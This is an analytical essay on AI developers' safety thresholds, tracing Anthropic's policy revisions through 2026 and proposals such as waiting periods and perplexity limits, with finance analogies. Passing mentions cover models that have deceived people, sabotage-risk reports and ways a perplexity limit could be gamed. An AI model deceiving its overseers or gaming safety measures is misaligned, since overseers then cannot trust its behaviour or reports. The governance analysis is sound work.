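Chen's team also tested its model on data that did not depend on the halts. Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* how the team used S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from its nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely than large rises. Volatility increased most steeply close to the trigger. This fits the model well, but a market near its trigger has by definition fallen a long way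 that day, and bad days tend to be volatile with or without a circuit breaker.

### Why researchers disagree about the cause

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 report a magnet effect. The proportion is similar among studies that used intraday prices (14 of 21). But most of the studies concern price limits on individual shares, and many cover the same few Asian markets, so the count exaggerates the amount of independent evidence. Studies of futures found the effect much less often.

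Some studies found the reverse. Arak and Cook found that after large overnight moves in US Treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back, and that this tendency was slightly stronger near the limit, which they called a repellent effect. Brogaard and Roshak studied 2,000 large US shares before and after regulators introduced limits in 2010, using shares without limits as a comparison group. Their results suggest that well-informed traders avoid prices near a limit so that they don't trigger it.

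Magnet effects are hard to establish mainly because nobody can observe the same day without the circuit breaker. The news that pushes a price towards a threshold is also a reason to sell, so heavy selling near the threshold does not show that the threshold caused it.

Choosing which days to study can also create a false magnet effect. If a researcher picks an arbitrary level with no rule attached, such as a fall of 6.3%, and looks only at days when the market reached it, prices will have been falling just beforehand on nearly all of those days, because otherwise they would not have reached it. A fair test also has to include days when the market came close and turned back. It should compare the real threshold with levels that trigger nothing, or with the same level before the rule existed.

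Even a real acceleration can have another cause. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, found that large Chinese investors deliberately pushed shares up to their daily ceiling and sold them the next day at a profit. This is a magnet effect in that the rule sped up the crossing, but the investors were motivated by profit rather than fear of being trapped.

Market-wide halts are also rare, and occurred in the United States on only five days between 1988 and 2020. The UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers* points out that a breaker may affect prices even when it does not fire, so its effects need not be rare. Taken together, the studies make a magnet effect fairly likely where the trigger is close to everyday price moves and the halt is long, as in China. The evidence is much weaker for brief American halts.

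### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

A magnet effect can occur only if people know where the threshold is and roughly how close they are to it. Crossing it must also put them at a disadvantage that they can avoid by acting early.

AI thresholds are public, but most are imprecise. METR and Anthropic could look at much of the same evidence and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its published threshold for automated research. Legal thresholds based on training computation are far more exact. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. A developer plans the size of a training run, so it knows before starting how close it will come to these thresholds.

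A vague threshold probably weakens the magnet effect. Sifat and Mohamad describe a later paper in which Subrahmanyam suggested that regulators make the timing of trading halts partly random, so that traders cannot plan around them. A developer that can't tell whether next month's model will count as Critical has similar trouble planning around the threshold. But unlike an investor, the developer makes the decision itself, so it can often predict the outcome better than outsiders can.

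Some thresholds impose much heavier burdens than others when a model crosses them. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons requires safeguards that the company has already built, so another model crossing it adds little burden. At its research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay only in two competitive situations. OpenAI's Critical level should create the strongest incentive, because it requires a halt to development. The compute thresholds mostly require testing, reporting and paperwork, which cost little compared with a training run of that size.

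Acting early helps a developer less than it helps a trader. A trader who sells before a halt escapes it completely, but a developer that releases a model before a test shows it to be dangerous still faces the legal and reputational risk of having a dangerous model on the market. OpenAI's policy also requires tests before major deployments, which blocks the simplest way of acting early, releasing a model before testing it.

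### What developers could do as a threshold approaches

#### Finish first

A halt on development restricts a developer much less once development is over. A developer that expects a worrying test result in a month therefore has a reason to complete its training run before then, or to start wide internal use before anyone makes a formal determination. It could do this without breaking any promise, and outsiders would notice only that it was busy for a few weeks.

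New laws create the same incentive, but the threshold is a date rather than a capability. The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and models already on the market by then got two extra years to comply. A company that wanted the extra time had reason to release its next model before that date. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. These releases are only weak evidence against a rush. Opus 4.1 was an update of a model already on sale, and the EU could not enforce the rules against anyone until August 2026, so the extra time may have been worth little.

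It is less clear whether OpenAI released Astra when it did to get ahead of stricter rules. The release came 16 days after the company announced that it would revise its framework, which is consistent with that motive. But OpenAI had already declared the model Critical, which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to avoid that determination.

#### Overtake a rival that has stopped

In a market, one investor's selling lowers the price for everyone, but one AI company's progress does not move another company's model closer to a threshold. A magnet effect between developers would therefore have to work through competition. If the leading company is about to reach a threshold and pause, its rivals have an unusually good chance to catch up, so they may speed up and reach the threshold earlier.

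This could also shorten the leader's pause. Under one of Anthropic's two promises, a delay can end once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it stopped with a four-month lead, rivals would catch up in four months at their usual pace, or in about 2.7 months at one and a half times that pace. The leader could then resume with less of its safety work done and a close competitor.

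Work can also move to places where a rule doesn't apply. Subrahmanyam considered a main market and a smaller one, and found that the prospect of a halt drove traders to the smaller market, where prices became more volatile. Similarly, a rule about public releases might encourage a developer to keep its best model for internal use, where fewer people can examine it.

#### Stay just below the line

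A threshold can also give developers a reason to stay below it. The policy works as intended if a developer keeps its models below a dangerous level by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. But if the developer keeps only the *measured* level low, by testing less thoroughly or shifting effort to methods the measure doesn't count, the danger remains without triggering a warning.

Chip makers have shown that a company can design precisely around a numerical threshold. In October 2022, the US restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. By November, Nvidia was selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that rate cut from 600 to 400. The government rewrote the rule a year later to cover the A800. A data rate is much easier to set exactly than a capability, so this case is better evidence about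 compute thresholds than about tests of dangerous ability.

Economists usually look for such behaviour by checking whether unusually many people report incomes just below the level where a tax rate rises. The equivalent for AI would be a cluster of models trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations and a shortage just above. If the thresholds caused the cluster, it should appear only after lawmakers proposed them, and there should be no cluster around numbers with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10²⁵.

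Outsiders would struggle to run this test, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. If an outside estimate can be off by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations could appear anywhere from 0.45 to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and the cluster would be hard to detect. The largest developers also have little reason to stop at 10²⁵ when their products depend on much larger runs. Clustering is more likely among smaller companies, because paperwork is a bigger share of their costs.

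There is even less evidence for a magnet effect at capability thresholds. Internal schedules would be convincing, for example, if they showed that a developer moved up the end of a training run because a determination was due. A regular pattern of runs ending just before scheduled tests would also count, if it were absent at developers with no threshold nearby. Faster progress near a threshold would not be enough, for the same reason that heavy selling near a trigger is not.

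### Who controls the approach

An investor who sees a trading halt coming cannot prevent it by holding back, because thousands of others are still selling and can push a price through its limit within minutes. It makes sense for each investor to sell early, even if everyone would prefer that nobody did. An AI developer, however, largely controls its own approach to a threshold. It decides how large a training run to start, how often to test the model during it, and whether to stop. It can also change the wording of its threshold, which no trader can do.

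This makes holding back more realistic for AI than it is in most markets. Besides OpenAI's pause over Astra, Anthropic postponed training its next model after telling investors that it might soon meet its research threshold, though it gave security work as the reason. Both companies slowed down near a threshold, but they did so under intense public scrutiny after a summer of security incidents, so their restraint may not be typical.

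The pull would be stronger if several developers were close together and each expected the others to carry on, because one company's restraint would then do little to delay the capability. It would also be hard to forecast. Chen and colleagues warn that estimates of how often a circuit breaker fires will be too low if they are based on data from before it existed, and a developer could make the same mistake by extending a trend from years when nothing depended on the threshold.

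A developer also has limited control over when a capability jump crosses a threshold. It can choose when to begin a training run and how much computing power to use, but it can't choose when during the run a new ability appears.

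## Thresholds that are rewritten or waived when they bind

A rule can also fail because the people who made it change it. A developer controls its own capability thresholds, so it can redefine one, or drop the promise attached to it, before a model crosses it. Investors can likewise move or cancel their own stop-losses, and researchers have measured what they do.

### Investors who move their own stops

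Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) studied 187,521 customers of an online broker who mostly bet on currencies with borrowed money, in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*. Whenever customers opened a position, the broker made them set a loss limit and a gain limit at which it would close automatically. They could move either limit until the price reached it.

Customers most commonly planned to close a position after a small loss but hold on for a larger gain. But when a position was losing money, they most commonly moved their loss limit further away. Adjusted for borrowing, the median position began with a gain limit 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time customers closed their positions, the loss limit was 5.5 points larger than the gain limit.

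Some of these customers may have changed their minds because of news. Heimer and colleagues ruled that out in an experiment where people knew the odds and could make up to 26 fair bets of 50 cents each. When people had to set binding limits in advance, 84% of those who chose to bet set a smaller limit for losses than for gains. People who played without limits were instead over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

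In another version, people set limits they could override. They were as willing to start betting as people with binding limits, which suggests they expected to obey their own rule, but 81% of those who reached a limit kept betting. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". This illusion can make an overridable rule worse than no rule if people take a risk only because they expect to follow the rule.

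Automatic selling helps people sell at a loss. In *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) had 72 people, mostly students, trade six imaginary assets. Those who sold by hand took 6% of their opportunities to sell at a loss. Those with automatic stops took 25%, even though they could change their limits every round and buy back immediately. A third group, who set limits but only received a reminder when the price reached one, took 5%. The difference is large, though the groups were small.

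The two studies are compatible. All the broker's customers had stops, so nobody can tell how much longer they would have held losing positions without stops.

A frontier safety policy works much like the reminder. When a model reaches a threshold, the company's leaders still decide whether to do what they had planned. Developers have a better excuse than the gamblers for changing their plans, because the odds of the bets never changed, while a developer learns a lot between writing a threshold and reaching it. Some of what it learns may be a good reason to revise the threshold.

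### Why a jump makes the promise harder to keep

Suppose a threshold calls for safeguards that take six months to build, and each month of holding back a finished model costs the developer $1 billion. With *W* months of warning, keeping the promise costs

$1 billion × (6 − *W*),

or nothing if *W* is six or more. Suppose also that breaking or rewriting the promise would cost $3 billion in lost trust, departing staff and legal trouble. A developer that cared only about money would keep its promise if it had at least three months of warning. (The numbers are invented.)

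With steady progress, the developer can build the safeguards while it trains the model, so it may never face a delay. If a jump leaves it one month of warning, the same promise, requiring the same safeguards, leads to a delay that costs $5 billion, and rewriting the promise becomes cheaper than keeping it.

A jump can also change the monthly cost of waiting. A much better model earns more, so delaying its release loses more revenue. But a developer that has jumped ahead alone can wait without losing many customers to an equally good rival, as Anthropic could with Claude Mythos Preview. The temptation to rewrite or waive a threshold should therefore be strongest when several developers have jumped at about the same time.

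Some safeguards could not be ready in time even with the longest realistic warning. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND judged that meeting its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". A developer that promised to meet that standard before continuing would have to pause indefinitely.

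### Anthropic's revisions from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic later described its first policy, from September 2023, as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That description appears in the October 2024 version and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), from May 2025.

In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic changed how it would decide that a model was below a threshold. The first policy had relied on tests specified in advance. Anthropic replaced them with an affirmative case, an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold. It explained that preset tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

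An affirmative case puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is useful when tests saturate. But the case fails only if someone with authority decides it isn't good enough, whereas a model can exceed a preset score whether or not anyone at the company wants it to.

In May 2025, Anthropic first activated its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. That month it also narrowed the accompanying security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model.

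The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause and moved its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. It kept the safeguards it already had. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also removed nuclear and radiological risks and any mention of cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as under "active assessment". Anthropic didn't explain the removal. Six weeks after the rewrite, it announced Mythos Preview and withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability.

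#### Five versions of one threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research more often than any other.

| Date | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | One level: fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year |
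| April 2026 | The same doubling, now explicitly in AI capabilities overall and not in researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Double both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, or full replacement of the company's researchers at a competitive cost |

The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required the company to publish an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could automate entry-level research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, but reported that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached it. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, it rewrote the policy and removed both the level and the promise of an affirmative case.

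Anthropic described the April rewording as a clarification, explaining that readers had found the February text ambiguous. Five days after the change, it announced Mythos Preview, which its technical staff estimated had made them about four times as productive. The reading Anthropic chose is reasonable, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power. But if the staff estimate was right, the model would have crossed the threshold under the reading Anthropic had just ruled out.

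Anthropic explains the July change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year. Chips and data then become scarcer, so progress would fall to 4 points a year without AI's help, but with it progress runs at 12. AI has tripled the pace, but progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before, so the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration, and that progress in this case might well continue at the same rate instead of accelerating further.

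That is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it leaves the company exposed to a jump. If the shortage ended and the underlying pace returned to 10 points a year, the same AI assistance would raise progress to 30, taking the company from below the threshold to far above it without any new AI ability.

At least one revision tightened part of the policy. In February, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must now also be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist.

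The dates of these changes are poor evidence of motive. People usually discover that a definition is unworkable when they try to apply it to a model near the threshold, which is also when the definition becomes inconvenient. Honest and self-serving changes would therefore tend to come at the same time.

### When competitors carry on

Anthropic's policy has always had a competitor clause, and Williams and Freund trace how it widened. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would also press the US government to regulate in that case.

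OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 version. It applies only after another developer has released a comparably dangerous system, whereas Anthropic could have acted on a forecast.

In 2026, Anthropic weakened the safeguards it commits to by default. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. It now promises to delay for stronger safeguards only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful. It has also promised a "significant effort" to match any competitor's better safeguard that costs no more, but not necessarily to delay for it.

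The new starting point matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether either delay clause applies. Without evidence about competitors, Anthropic is now free to continue, whereas the old policy would have kept the strong safeguards in place.

#### When a lone pause reduces total risk

Suppose a careful developer and a careless one must each decide whether to pause and add safeguards. The careful developer's model carries 4 units of risk and the careless one's carries 6. A pause lowers either model's risk to 1. If only one developer pauses, the other may keep its pace or rush to take advantage, and rushing adds 4 units to its own risk.

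| Who pauses | Profit: careful, careless | Total risk if the other keeps its pace | Total risk if the other rushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5, 5 | 4 + 6 = 10 | No change |
| Only the careful developer | 2, 8 | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Only the careless developer | 8, 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| Both | 5, 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | No change |

If both developers paused, they would be as well off as if both continued, and everyone would be much safer. But each earns more by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the other to stop.

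A lone pause reduces total risk if it removes more of the developer's own risk than it adds to its rival's. A rival that rushes in response adds 4 units of risk. The careful developer's pause removes only 3, so it would then raise total risk, which is Anthropic's argument. The careless developer's pause removes 5, so it reduces total risk whether or not the rival rushes.

The argument against pausing alone is weakest after a jump. Suppose the careful developer's new model carries 12 units of risk instead of 4, and its rival's carries 6. If neither pauses, the total is 18. If the careful developer pauses and its rival rushes, the total is 11. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead fits this reasoning, but it covers only models past the automated-research threshold. A jump in the ability to design pathogens could also make pausing worthwhile, but no delay clause would apply.

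The table leaves out the possibility that a pause persuades others to be more careful. Williams and Freund think a pause under the old policy would have credibly signaled danger and might have prompted collective action. There is little experience to test this against. Anthropic did not join OpenAI's pause in August 2026 but announced its own delay in November.

### The dispute over the dropped promise

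Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce public evidence of danger that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. But it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

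Governments also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat the levels' purpose.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the competitor clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the promise and said why. They prefer the third, and think that regular public reports on risk, including the risk from internal models, partly make up for the loss.

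They also describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. A jump would have made this problem worse. Severe consequences can therefore lead a company to measure less honestly. Dropping them removes some of that pressure, but it also makes honest measurement less useful because the results trigger less action.

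However, Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government intervention, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would have the same effect. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the new reporting. Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

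Many people had nevertheless thought the policy was binding. Critics say that Anthropic employees described it to them that way, and that some people made career decisions on that basis. The competitor clause was in a footnote, and according to Williams and Freund, the company failed to correct the impression that the promise was firm. This is a serious complaint even if the new policy is better. Like the gamblers with limits they could override, people may have accepted a risk they would otherwise have refused, because they believed there was a way out.

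Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy was always open to revision. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the public interest. But Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no chance to object first. This makes the policy closer to a statement of current intentions than to a promise.

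Some critics propose retroactive commitments, in which a developer asks what it would have promised several years ago, before much money depended on the answer, and keeps that promise now. For example, a cautious developer in 2020 might have promised to pause if its AI seemed to deceive people, and models have since done so. Retroactive commitments would prevent developers from changing a threshold just as they reach it. But whoever writes these commitments today knows what models can do and can choose thresholds that models have already crossed. Early guesses can also be wrong, as Anthropic decided about its original threshold for self-replication.

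### Safeguards built without a pause

The best defence of the old policy is that it acted as a deadline, making the company do work it would otherwise have put off. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The company needed them to meet its own standard, and activated them in May 2025 without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since published similar frameworks, and some have built similar classifiers.

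This is good evidence that a threshold can lead to real safeguards without a pause, but weaker evidence that the policy was necessary, because most of the evidence is Anthropic's own account and the company might have built some protection anyway for legal or commercial reasons. The classifiers were also missing from its contractor platforms for eleven months, so the deadline did more to get them built than to get them applied everywhere.

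The classifiers were difficult but achievable, and Anthropic had well over a year between publishing its policy and needing them. When safeguards looked impossible for the company to build alone, it changed the requirement. A capability jump makes such changes more likely, because safeguards that are achievable in 18 months may be impossible to build in two months.

Since February, Anthropic has relied on a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. One was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company finished this on 6 October, almost three months early. So a goal can lead to work even when missing it would not delay a model. But Anthropic chose a goal it was moderately confident of reaching, and it judged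 the result itself. A goal that conflicts with a release date will be a harder test.

In November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model, which shows that the company can still slow down without a rule. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security by January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates and that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Although one day's share price proves little, the rise does not support the idea that investors punish every delay.

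Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The same objection applies to discretionary pauses, because outsiders have to trust that the company's leaders will stop when they should, including after a capability jump, when they would give up the most by stopping.

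## Commitments designed to withstand jumps

A developer is less likely to keep a commitment if a jump in capabilities has made doing so ruinous. Several designs try to prevent this. Some give the developer more time or put safeguards in place early, while others change what triggers the response or how drastic the first response is.

### Buffers and forecasts

A wide enough buffer protects against both gaps and slow reactions. Let *b* be the buffer and *J* the largest jump the developer wants to withstand, both in months of ordinary progress. Let *g* be the pace of progress after the jump, as a multiple of the ordinary pace. If the developer needs *R* + *D* + *L* months to recognise a crossing, decide what to do and prepare safeguards, the buffer has to satisfy

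*b* ≥ *J* + *g*(*R* + *D* + *L*).

In the earlier example, those delays added up to 5.5 months. With a five-month jump, about the size of Claude Mythos Preview's, the buffer must be 10.5 months. If progress also doubles in speed, the buffer must be 16 months.

Anthropic's original sixfold buffer covered just under ten months of growth at ninefold per year, so it was roughly the right size for one such jump. But waiting for the next scheduled test could use up more than seven of those months. When Anthropic dropped the buffer, it admitted that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. To verify a sixfold buffer, testers have to predict what specific abilities a model with six times the effective compute would have, and researchers have found specific abilities much harder to forecast than overall progress.

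The policy that replaced the fixed buffer called for informal forecasts of how much test results might improve before the next full round of testing. Such forecasts were more realistic than a fixed buffer, but a forecast that extends the old trend will miss a jump. Anthropic still listed the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" among the limitations of its August 2026 risk assessment.

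In its first framework, Google DeepMind planned to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It set early-warning scores to flag a model that might reach a dangerous level before the next test. The buffer these scores provide therefore depends on the testing interval. If the safeguards take another four months to build, the developer needs four more months of buffer or has to hold the model back.

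The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of what a model can do, and safeguards that people get around. Signatories also estimate when they will reach the next tier of risk. These are the right things to allow for, but the Code sets no minimum margin, so a developer that expects smooth progress can still choose a small one.

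The main drawback of a buffer is that it applies safeguards to models that are not yet dangerous. A developer with a 16-month buffer would have to act 16 months before ordinary progress made its models dangerous. That may be tolerable if the safeguard is a classifier for questions about pathogens, but few companies would accept halting development that early.

### Protection bought in advance

Investors who worry about gaps can pay a premium for a put option, which gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price until a set date, however far the market has fallen. Suppose a share costs $100 and a three-month put with a selling price of $90 costs $2, a realistic price for a moderately volatile share. The table compares this put with a stop-loss at $90.

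| What happens in the three months | Investor's wealth with the stop-loss | Investor's wealth with the put |
|---|---|---|
| The share stays at $100 | $100 | $98 |
| It gaps to $70 and stays there | $70 | $88 |
| It dips to $90, then returns to $100 | $90 | $98 |

The put does better after a gap and after a whipsaw, but it costs money when nothing happens. After a little over two quiet years, the premiums add up to the $18 the put would save in the gap.

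A developer can have safeguards running before it knows whether it needs them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it activated its biological and chemical classifiers for the release of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software by itself. It treated the model as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

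A safeguard that is already running can protect people before the developer has recognised that a model crossed a threshold, decided how to respond and built something new. That is why Anthropic could protect Mythos Preview against biological misuse without first determining whether it had crossed the threshold.

Safeguards add to the cost of running a model and burden its users. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an early version of its classifiers added about 24% to the computing cost of running a model and raised the share of ordinary requests the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. The burden on biologists is much larger than on the average user.

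Unlike a put, which pays more the further the price falls, a safeguard does not become stronger as the model does. A classifier built to stop novices may not stop a well-funded laboratory, so a large enough jump can make the protection inadequate. A safeguard also does not help if it is switched off, as Anthropic's classifiers were for contractors, or if nobody has built one for the ability that jumps. Precautionary activation still has the best record of these designs, because two companies have used it on real products and the safeguards were available for later models.

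### Waiting periods and limits on step size

A developer can also slow down by default, without waiting for a test to show that a model has crossed a threshold. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow AI improvement so that risk prevention could keep up. In a November essay, he proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

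The wait would give safety staff time with a new model before the model began to speed up development of its successor. If a 60-day ban on research use had begun when Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, it would have lasted until 25 April. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment would have ended on 10 March. Neither wait would stop staff from using the model for other work, or a thief from copying it.

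#### How much delay a wait produces

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled several such measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates for the waits and for Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting companies to using 15% of their computing power for research that makes models more capable.

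| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | About a year to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI |

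Apart from the cap, these are medians with wide uncertainty. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These results are similar to the earlier estimates but don't independently support them, because both depend on the same forecasting model.

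The waits have modest effects because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research *k* times as fast as its predecessor does, a wait of *w* days costs the developer

*w*(1 − 1/*k*)

days of research at the new speed. For *k* = 1.3, a 60-day wait costs 14 days. For *k* = 3, it costs 40. (The values of *k* are invented.) A waiting period therefore slows a developer more after a large jump than after a small improvement, which is what a commitment designed for jumps should do.

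The six-week delay affects only the start of one training run, and research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but it is still good evidence that the delay will do little to slow AI. It is weaker evidence on whether the delay is worthwhile, because Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and the teams doing that work get six more weeks however little the delay slows the rest of the field.

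*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a six-week pause is substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on the post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they don't know Anthropic's original schedule.

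#### Whether a longer delay is needed

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue during them.

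Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a 90-day wait is useful mostly as practice, but it could be very valuable if a few extra months are enough to finish specific safeguards.

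#### What starts and ends a wait

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, sets out a version that outsiders could check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, it could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release a named version early to deal with a specific incident.

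The proposal lets the developer keep training during the wait. A ban on further training would encourage the developer to submit fewer versions for testing, and methods would keep improving during the wait, which could lead to a larger capability jump when training resumed. But if training continues, the model could improve while testers examine an older version, so the auditor would have to decide how much a new version can differ from the tested one before it needs another wait.

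The wait would apply only to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete it. Amodei's proposal has a similar condition, so both still rely on someone to measure capability. A wrong measurement, though, would cause a delay of a few weeks rather than an indefinite halt.

Larsen and Dean's cap avoids that problem because auditors would measure how a company uses its computers. In their example, the share of computing power spent on making models more capable falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers and to other research. The cap is a far heavier burden than a 14-day wait, and a new idea could still produce a jump with little computing power.

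A limit on step size would restrict how much each model can improve on the last. Because average overshoot grows with the square of the step, preventing a few very large steps would help more than slightly shortening all of them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a related limit based on perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to go below a set perplexity until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

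Developers can measure perplexity continuously during pretraining, a practical advantage over most capability tests. Pachocki acknowledged that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game it. For example, a company could train an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would look misleadingly poor. They still think a perplexity limit would be useful alongside other measures.

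### Triggers on the rate of change

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of progress, which is meant to trigger a response to acceleration before models pass other thresholds. Anthropic compares the new pace only with an earlier pace that lasted at least three generations of models. The threshold is met only if automated research plausibly caused much of the increase.

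How much warning such a trigger gives depends on how quickly anyone can detect the change. On Anthropic's index, doubling the pace of progress adds about 13.6 points a year. The September score for Mythos 5.1 was uncertain by roughly 5.4 points either way, so the extra progress would take about five months to exceed that uncertainty.

Suppose progress doubles in speed when two dangerous capability levels are 12 and 24 months away at the ordinary pace. After five months, the developer has made ten months of ordinary progress. At the doubled pace, the nearer level is now one month away and the farther one is seven months away. If the developer needs 4.5 months to decide and build safeguards, a trigger at this point leaves enough time for only the farther level.

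#### An estimate close to the threshold

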